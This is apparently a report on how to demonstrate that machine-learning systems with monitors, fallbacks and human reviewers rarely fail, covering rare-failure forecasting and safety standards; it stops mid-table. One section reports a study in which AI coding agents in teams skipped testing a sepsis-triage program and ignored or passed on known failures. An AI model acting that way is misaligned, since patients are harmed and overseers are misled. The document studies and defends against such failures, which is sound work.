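Engineers don't need to know how failures overlap if the safeguard is so simple that it may contain no dangerous fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby analyse a system with two parts, which they call channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and it fails on a share p_A of the occasions when the system must act. Channel B is simple. It may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail critically however long it runs, and q_B is the probability that it is not. The argument goes as follows:

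1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect, that never happens.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is p_A × q_B.

The multiplication in step 4 is valid because whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the input. An input that makes A fail is probably a hard one, so an imperfect B is more likely than usual to fail on it too, but step 3 already allows for the worst that a fault in B could do. If A fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000.

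Safety assessors don't know these two probabilities exactly, and their estimates may be linked. If they see A fail in testing, for instance, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby cover such common causes with a third number, C:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × q_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which raises the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. A hundredfold cut in the probability that B is imperfect, to 1 in 10,000, would only lower the total to just over 1 in 100,000, because it can't go below C. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to the problem of linked estimates in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*.

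q_B is a degree of belief, since B either has a fault or doesn't. The best grounds for a low q_B are a precise statement of the safety requirement, a machine-checked proof that B meets it, and extensive testing without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would invalidate the claim, and they would then replace B entirely.

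They based the argument on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor. Some pacemakers similarly have a basic hardware circuit that backs up their software. Sha's baseline controller could qualify too, if engineers also verified the rule that switches to it.

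Most of the fallbacks and monitors that companies use with AI, such as radiologists, guard classifiers and older language models, make mistakes, so q_B is 1 and the limit is no better than p_A, the failure rate of the model alone. These safeguards can still prevent many failures, but engineers have to measure how many by testing them on the inputs the model fails on.

A safeguard that works as designed can still miss a failure if it checks for the wrong condition. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Commands from the computer controlling the fuel pumps were not reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that device's alarms unless both pump-control computers had failed.

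In 1997 a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they struggled to regain control. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked as its designers had specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have helped.

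### AI agents that leave the checking to others

Safeguards can also fail together because each relies on the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose one inspector catches 90 percent of dangerous faults. Two who worked just as carefully and independently would miss only 1 percent. But if each relaxed because of the other and caught only 60 percent, together they would miss 16 percent, more than the 10 percent that one careful inspector would miss.

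*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in AI agents. Either one agent or a team of nine was asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine ran on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because even a program that treated no one unnecessarily would cost about $1,445 per patient at that detection rate.

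With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The researchers had a language model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Those that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it, and some ignored it or left it to another agent. After the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. That fits diffusion of responsibility, although the analysis can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap. The behaviours explained less of the gap in a second task, recommending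 news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also be dangerous. In the most reliable remedy they found, the manager explicitly made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. Appointing the coder without writing the document worked less consistently. The document alone helped modestly and did not lead to more testing, so the researchers think it mainly made the agents' decisions more cautious.

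Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. Telling each coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either.

All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. The safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of its team. It can make sure someone tests the finished program, but it may misjudge the same patients as the agents whose work it checks.

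## Whether a very low failure probability can be demonstrated

If a model and its safeguards rarely fail, most tests of them will end without a failure, and engineers have to work out what a clean record proves. Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. A system that fails more often than 3/n would therefore probably have failed during the test, so after a test with no failures, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces this "rule of three" to two papers from the early 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons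 who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can claim with the same confidence only that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100.

Supporting a claim of one failure in a million inputs takes three million trials without a failure, and a claim of one in a billion takes three billion. A single failure during the test raises the three million to about 4.7 million. To have a good chance of passing, the system must also fail much less often than claimed. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million will get through three million trials without a failure only 5 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 28 million.

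The rule holds only if the trials are independent and use inputs like those the system will meet in use. A car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces three million in 28 hours, but pictures of the same few roads on the same day amount to far fewer than three million independent trials. The system also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so engineers can trust the repaired version only after another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network can change its answers on any input, so a company that updates its model faces the same problem.

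### How long the tests would take

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test aircraft software to see it fail. To have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, software must run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

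Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing time enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system under test, its total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. For another program, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

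Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day in use, and engineers can test it on ten inputs a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. A model that reads mammograms is a little like this, because a computer can read stored images much faster than patients arrive. But someone also has to establish the right answer for each image, and they note that checking answers often takes longer than running the program. Three million mammograms with reliable answers would be almost thirty times the number of women in the Swedish MASAI trial.

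*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, makes the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

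That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths at all. To estimate a failure rate to within 20 percent, also with 95 percent confidence, Kalra and Paddock need this many failures:

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take about 400 years to drive. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could support a claim about the injury rate.

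Larger fleets greatly shorten these times. Three thousand cars, roughly the number in Waymo's recall of December 2025, would cover 275 million miles in five months at the same pace. But a fleet of that size is already carrying passengers, so the company would get this evidence too late to inform its decision to deploy the cars. It would probably also have changed the software during those months.

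### What people believed before the test

The rule of three treats a clean record as the only evidence. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer already believes and updates it. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

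A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. The same formula applies to inputs, so a model that has handled three million without a failure has a one in four chance of failing at least once in the next million.

An observer with good reasons for confidence can conclude more, but most of the conclusion comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to believe that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

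A good record with earlier products is one possible reason to expect a very low failure probability. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short, which is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a million.

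*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, applies this reasoning to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Its author argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Engineers can learn more from each test input if they measure how close it came to causing a failure. If a language model gives a harmful answer to a query once in a thousand tries, the query will nearly always look safe in a test that tries it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

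ψ = −log(−log p)

The score is about −2.2 if p is 1 in 10,000, −1.5 if it is 1 in 100, and 0.4 if it is 1 in 2. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method uses this straight line as follows:

1. Score every query in the test set.
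2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores, which gives a and b.
3. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
4. Convert that score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line passes through a score of −2.0 for one query in 100 and −1.5 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold drop in frequency then adds 0.5 to the score.

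| One query in | Score | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

None of the 1,000 queries would get a harmful answer more than about once in a hundred tries, but the forecast is that a company receiving 100,000 queries will see one that gets a harmful answer about a fifth of the time.

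To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, all meant to get instructions for making it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. When they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, the forecast was too low 72 percent of the time. The fit of such a curve depends mostly on the ordinary scores, so it can be badly wrong about the tail.

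Small risks can also add up across many queries, even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk.

The researchers acknowledge that their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, and that they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working.

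### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two assumptions behind the forecast. The line has to stay straight beyond the tested scores, and the test set has to include the kinds of input that produce the highest scores. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case the line would describe only the harmless majority. A million queries in use would include about a hundred that use the trick.

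Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the highest probability was about 60 times the forecast.

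If a model's behaviour on common inputs contains little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting method can't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model so that its behaviour on rare inputs would be easier to forecast. At each step, the training program randomly splits a large set of inputs into a small group and a large group, forecasts the large group's highest scores from the small group, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error.

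A model can also become more predictable by becoming riskier. An early version had no safeguard against this, and the highest probability that a model would reveal a secret password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. In the main version, the forecast error can therefore only push each score towards lower risk.

The researchers built two main tests in which the small set usually lacked a rare, dangerous kind of input. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and in the other, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without falling into traps. Training made the typical forecast error roughly eight times smaller in the password test and four times smaller in the trap test (the squared error fell by factors of about 60 and 14).

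Simpler methods did much worse than forecastability training on the password test, where none cut the squared error by more than a factor of 6. But on the trap test, ordinary training to improve the agent's performance cut the squared error by a factor of 15. Forecastability training had an advantage there only when the researchers also applied a statistical correction to the forecasts. With the correction, forecastability training cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

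On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The researchers trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested each on the same kinds of task it was trained on.

Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password test, the score covered only the start of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one of their larger models. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model never did.

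### Making rare failures common

Engineers can also reduce the testing needed by producing failures more often than they would occur naturally, then correcting the estimate to account for this. In a million inputs, the hypothetical model from the first section fails on about 110, and 100 of those are among the 10,000 hard inputs. With hard and ordinary inputs in their natural proportions, engineers would have to test about 870,000 to see 96 failures, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within 20 percent. If they could recognise hard inputs, they could instead test 30,000 hard ones and 110,000 ordinary ones, then combine the two failure rates, weighting the hard rate by 1 percent and the ordinary rate by 99 percent. The estimate would be about as precise with a sixth of the testing.

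The correction is only as accurate as the weights. If a bad winter doubled the number of hard inputs, the estimate would be about half the true failure rate.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual results. Engineers alter a language model so that it fails often, collect answers from it, and weight each failure by how likely the original model was to write that answer:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ over failures y of p(y)/q(y)

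Here n is the number of answers collected, and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and altered models write answer y. If the altered model fails on 100 of 1,000 answers, and the original model is one ten-thousandth as likely to write each of those 100, the original model's estimated failure probability is 1 in 100,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of rare harmful answers by steering a language model's internal activity towards them. These estimates can supply the elicitation probability of each query that Jones and colleagues' forecasts need, which otherwise takes many samples to measure. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. This objection matters less for text that nobody acts on than for an agent with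 access to real websites.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz introduced a method for estimating rates of rare failures in models that have had extra safety training. In their main example, they trained a model to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand answers typically contain no failure, and measuring the failure rates directly, before and after the training, took a few hundred thousand answers.

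*Amplify.* Safety training changed the probability of each possible next word, so ALE reverses the change and exaggerates it:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant

Setting α = −1 gives the safer model, and α = 0 gives the model before safety training. Larger values of α usually make the failure more common.

In the locate step, ALE tries a range of values of α and measures how far the model's answers move from those at α = 0. Nobody has to judge the answers. From these measurements, it picks a value at which failures should be common but their rate has not yet begun to level off. In the example, this value was 4.5.

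*Estimate.* The researchers judged 1,024 answers at that value and found 124 failures, a rate of 12 percent. The word probabilities also show how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as α rises. Averaged over the failures, this gives the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. A straight line then leads back to the rare rate:

P(target) = P(α*) × e^(s × (target − α*))

where α* is the chosen value. If the slope were 1.5, for example, the safer model at α = −1 would have a failure rate of 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 1 in 32,000.

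Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct measurements, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Of the estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. Two of the other four involved longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. One of these two was about eight times too low, and the other was five times too high. In the first case, exaggerating the change had produced few of the faulty programs that the real model writes, so the slope came mostly from other failures.

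Importance sampling on the same answers sometimes produced larger errors. In one case, none of the real model's faulty programs appeared among the exaggerated model's failures, and the estimate was nearly 80 times too low. When almost all of them appeared, importance sampling was more accurate than the straight line. But engineers can't tell which situation applies without the direct measurements that the method is supposed to replace.

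The tests covered only one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. ALE estimates how often a model fails on given prompts, so by itself it can't reveal an untested prompt that makes the model fail every time.

### What each strategy has to prove

The four strategies need evidence for different claims, and testing suits some of those claims better than others.

| Strategy | Claim | What testing can support | What needs proof or argument |
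|---|---|---|---|
| Failsafe | Model, monitor and fallback rarely fail together | A moderate joint failure rate | A very low joint failure rate |
| Narrower operating range | The system stays in its range and works well there | Moderate failure rates in each listed condition | That the list includes every condition that matters |
| Interpretable model | The rule is right, and so is its specification | How often the rule fails on typical inputs | That the rule meets its specification, and that the specification fits the world |
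| Lower performance variance | The tail is thin | The middle of the distribution and the nearer part of the tail | That the tail keeps its shape further out |

**Failsafe.** Testing the monitor separately saves effort only if engineers can produce realistic failures more easily than by running the model on ordinary inputs. Suppose the hypothetical model needs a failsafe that reduces its failures from 110 per million to 1. Even with a perfect fallback, the monitor may miss only 1 in 110 of the model's failures. By the rule of three, engineers would have to see it catch about 330 failures in a row to show that it meets this limit. The model would need about three million inputs to produce that many failures, and showing that the whole system meets its target would take the same number of inputs without a failure.

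Multiplying the parts' failure rates doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if two failed together once in ten million hours instead, a hundred years of testing would still most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. For very low rates, engineers therefore need the kind of argument that Littlewood and Rushby made for a simple, possibly perfect safeguard.

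A company that narrows a system's operating range has to show that the system stays inside that range and performs well there. Testing can usually establish that a car drives only in permitted areas and at permitted times, but a fog detector is harder to test.

Narrowing the range greatly reduces the number of clean trials needed for a claim about every condition, though not the number needed for one overall claim. At three million trials per combination, the 240 combinations of road, weather, light and speed in the earlier example would need 720 million trials, while four combinations would need 12 million. If the system is also small and has a few numerical inputs, engineers may be able to prove its behaviour throughout the range, but they have to rely on tests for large vision networks. The National Academies committee concludes that machine-learning components will fall short of safety-critical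 standards until researchers redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy across the whole range.

**Interpretable model.** A proof about a readable rule covers every input, so the rule of three doesn't limit it. Littlewood and Strigini identify two remaining risks. The proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. The proof's formal description of the system and its surroundings may also not match the real ones. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Machine checking has since made errors in proofs much less likely, but it doesn't help when the description is wrong, as it was for the monitor on the American Airlines A300.

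When nobody can write a specification, as with mammograms, a readable model needs as many failure-free trials as an opaque one. If specialists read the model and find nothing dangerous, that is a further reason for confidence, but it is hard to quantify.

**Lower performance variance.** Tests can measure the mean and spread of a model's performance well, but without an assumption about the shape of the tail, the upper bound that Cantelli's inequality gives on the failure probability is far too high. Jones and colleagues' straight line is such an assumption. Engineers can check it only within the range of their data, and Butler and Finelli see little reason to expect a statistical model that is accurate at moderate failure rates to stay accurate at very low ones. A low forecast beyond that range therefore depends on an untested assumption about the tail.

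A company can keep collecting data after release so that each forecast extrapolates only a little beyond what it has already observed. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries received so far and refitting the line as more arrive. The company could then forecast how much longer it can run the model at low risk.

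## What happens when the strategies are combined

Testing can seldom show that one strategy is enough, so engineers usually combine several. The common argument for this is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason popularized in the study of accidents. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes where it fails to stop hazards, and a hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Leech and colleagues apply the model to machine learning with four slices: systemic safety (a strong safety culture, plus AI that detects and blocks hazards early), monitoring, robustness, and alignment (giving AI systems goals that reflect human values).

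As with the two stop-sign detectors, the benefits of two slices multiply only if their holes are unrelated.

### Two layers in the worked example

The hypothetical model fails on about 110 inputs in a million. Excluding snow leaves about 33 failures, counting those of a fallback that handles the excluded inputs and fails once in 10,000. Adding the failsafe instead leaves about 23. The exclusion therefore leaves 30 percent of the failures, and the failsafe 21 percent. If these reductions multiplied, using both would leave:

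110 × 0.30 × 0.21 ≈ 7

That is too optimistic, even if the gaps in the two layers are unrelated, because both layers deal mainly with hard inputs and leave nearly all of the 10 or so failures on ordinary inputs.

The result can be much worse than 7. Suppose the monitor already stops all 8,000 hard inputs that occur in snow, and half of the other 2,000. It still stops 90 percent of hard inputs, as before. If the owner now excludes snow as well, the sum is:

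1. The exclusion sends 30,000 inputs to the fallback, which fails on 3 of them.
2. Of the 2,000 hard inputs that remain, the monitor stops 1,000. The model handles the other 1,000 and fails on 10.
3. Of the 968,000 ordinary inputs that remain, the monitor stops 19,360 by mistake. The model handles the other 948,640 and fails on 9.5.
4. The fallback also handles the 20,360 inputs that the monitor stopped, and fails on 2.

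The total is about 25, slightly more than with the failsafe alone. Excluding snow prevents no failures on hard inputs here, because the monitor would have stopped all those inputs anyway. But it sends about 21,600 more ordinary inputs to a fallback that fails on them ten times as often as the model.

The outcome depends on which hard inputs the monitor misses, even though it misses 1,000 in every row of this table.

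| Hard inputs the monitor misses | Failsafe alone | Failsafe and snow exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All outside snow | about 23 | about 25 |
| Spread evenly | about 23 | about 17 |
| All in snow | about 23 | about 15 |

A layer helps only with failures that the other layers miss. To predict how much a new layer will help, engineers need to know which inputs cause the 10 percent of failures that the monitor misses.

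They seldom know this exactly, which is a reason to keep a layer that looks redundant. Suppose the monitor misses half of the hard inputs in snow. The failsafe alone would then leave about 62 failures per million, but with snow excluded the total would stay at 25. Excluding snow adds about 2 failures per million if the monitor works as expected and prevents about 38 if it doesn't. On these figures, the exclusion is worth keeping if the chance that the monitor is that bad exceeds about 1 in 20. Hansson made a similar case for lifeboats on an unsinkable ship.

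Adding a layer can also make a helpful change harmful. The earlier example of robust training, which cut failures on hard inputs tenfold but tripled them on ordinary ones, lowered the total from 110 to about 40. With the failsafe in place, the same training raises the total from 23 to about 33, because the monitor already handles most of the hard inputs, so the added failures on ordinary inputs outweigh the ones the training prevents.

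### How the strategies affect one another

One strategy can make another stronger or weaker, unlike in the Swiss cheese model, where adding a slice doesn't change the holes in the others.

An interpretable model can be more useful as a fallback than as a replacement. One of the interpretable models considered earlier failed on 3 in 100,000 ordinary inputs and 1 in 200 hard ones. As a full replacement, it would fail about 80 times in a million. As the failsafe's fallback, it would handle 9,000 hard inputs and 19,800 ordinary ones and fail on about 46, for a system total of about 65. The total is lower because the opaque model still handles most ordinary inputs, on which it fails less often. But it is nearly three times the total with a fallback that fails once in 10,000. To get closer to that rate, engineers may have to give the interpretable model an easier task, such as stopping the car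 instead of driving it.

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes combining a more transparent design with a monitor. His example uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the middle of a runway and how far it has turned. The network first extracts a few numbers, each meant to represent one physical quantity, and a linear formula turns them into the answer. The system runs several versions of the model together and uses them to detect unfamiliar images. Engineers can test whether each number follows only its intended quantity, but the step from pixels to numbers remains opaque.

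A narrower operating range makes a monitor easier to calibrate because the calibration data has fewer conditions to cover. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must closely match the conditions the system operates in after deployment. The conformal method described earlier needed 99 successful attempts to set one limit on the average false-alarm rate. A separate limit for each of the 240 combinations of road, weather, light and speed in the earlier example would require 23,760 successful attempts, compared with 396 for the four combinations in the narrow range.

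However, the monitor is then calibrated only for the narrow range, so it may be least reliable when the layer that keeps the system within that range fails. For example, if a car's fog detector misses fog, the car drives on with a monitor not calibrated for fog.

Robust training can also conflict with a narrow operating range. The National Academies warn that a single model trained to cope with every change in conditions may become so conservative that it performs poorly. They suggest that mixing several models or switching between them is likely to work better. For example, a car could have one model for dry roads and another for wet ones. But the component that chooses between them can also make mistakes, so developers would need evidence that three components are reliable instead of one.

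### Failures that become harder to recognise

Robust training may also reduce the number of failures but make those that remain harder for a monitor to recognise. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one, because many monitors check for low confidence or disagreement, and training that makes a model steadier may remove mostly the failures that show those signs.

Majority voting can remove many of the same failures that a monitor would catch by comparing several tries. In the earlier example, half of the model's 100 failures on hard inputs were random. Voting removed nearly all of these and left the mistakes that the model repeats on every try. The monitor can also catch many of the random failures, because the answers differ between tries, but it has almost nothing left to detect after voting. Engineers who added the separate benefits of voting and monitoring together would count many of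 the same failures twice.

Burton describes a similar difference in pedestrian detection. If a camera system misses a pedestrian in one image, later processing can often correct the error using the images before and after. Several misses in a row are harder to detect. Some errors may have no effective remedy during operation, in which case engineers have to prevent them in training.

Some indirect evidence supports the conjecture. Leech and colleagues report that modern learning methods have greatly improved average performance but produce models that are consistently overconfident compared with simpler ones. These modern models make fewer mistakes, but their confidence is a less reliable warning of the mistakes they do make. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust training, which could also make failures easier for a monitor to detect by giving the network more meaningful features.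 A direct test would run the same monitor on a model before and after robust training and compare the share of failures it catches.

### People who watch for rare failures

Many safety plans end with a person checking the cases a machine is unsure about, but people become less reliable at finding things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this with radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. The session differed from ordinary work in other ways too, and people may look harder when they know they are being tested.

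In the worked example, only about one in 320 of the inputs seen by a human fallback would be dangerous. If that person missed 12 percent of the roughly 90 dangerous cases, the system would fail about 33 times in a million. If they missed 30 percent, it would fail about 50 times.

Improving the model could therefore make the person worse at catching dangerous cases. Suppose better training cuts the dangerous cases among the diverted inputs from 90 to 9, and the person's miss rate rises from 12 to 30 percent as a result. The person then misses about 3 dangerous cases instead of about 11, so the combination is still safer, but the improvement is about fourfold rather than tenfold.

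Airport security partly solves this problem by having X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a fake weapon to a real bag. Screeners then see threats more often, and supervisors can measure how many they miss. A company could add known failures to its reviewers' queue in the same way, although this would take up some of their time.

In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person can realistically perform the expected role in both normal and abnormal conditions.

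### General safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends combining measures in a fixed order. Engineers first make the design as safe as they can, then add guards and protective devices, and finally tell users about the remaining risks. A narrower operating range and an interpretable model belong mainly to the first step, and a failsafe belongs to the second.

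ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, gives guidance on using AI in the second step. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without requiring them. These methods include switching to another system when a detector finds a problem, keeping the AI's behaviour within safe limits, using several different components for the same task, and training for robustness. ISO/IEC does not require interpretable models, but notes that a model that is neither transparent nor complete is hard to show to be safe enough to meet requirements. Some existing safety standards forbid AI altogether.

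*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the guidance to refuelling ships with hydrogen. An AI system estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking and predicts where it will spread, so that operators can act early. One component checks the incoming data, another monitors the AI for unfamiliar inputs and unusual behaviour, and the operators can override the AI's output. An independent emergency system with conventional logic closes the valves when the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. This corresponds to TR 5469's usage level D, in which the AI has no influence on the safety function.

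Because the shutdown doesn't depend on the AI, an AI error should at worst leave the operators without an early warning or prompt them to act unnecessarily. But both systems use the same sensor readings, so if a sensor reads too low, the AI may predict no danger and the shutdown may not activate. Flehmig and colleagues tested their predictions on data from an experimental channel, not on a ship.

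TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is meant to contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps develop safety functions. Engineers are supposed to use it with existing standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will give examples, and the comment period on its draft closed in April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

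### Rules for cars and aircraft

Carmakers use several standards together, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes what each one covers. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that can't see a pedestrian against the sun. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole vehicle.

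ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800, extends the first two to AI. ISO says that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements, so developers have to build a safety argument for each project. The document covers defining the range of inputs, choosing a design, and measures during operation. It also calls for developers to re-evaluate the argument regularly after release. ISO received proposals in February 2026 for a new version in several parts, including one on general requirements, according to ISO/IEC/ITU's list of proposed standards, *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026).

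UL 4600 also centres on a safety argument. The National Academies describe it as requiring evidence and logical reasoning for each safety claim, including claims about design decisions, risks and testing. A carmaker can use any of the four strategies if it can support them with that evidence and reasoning.

In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each branch of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new version of its guidance. The framework calls for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operating range, including robustness tests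 and performance monitoring. It also calls for explanations suited to the situation and a workable human role, with ways to override the system and recover from errors. Requiring explanations is weaker than requiring an interpretable model, because a developer can add explanations to an opaque model.

| Text | Requires | Describes or allows | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
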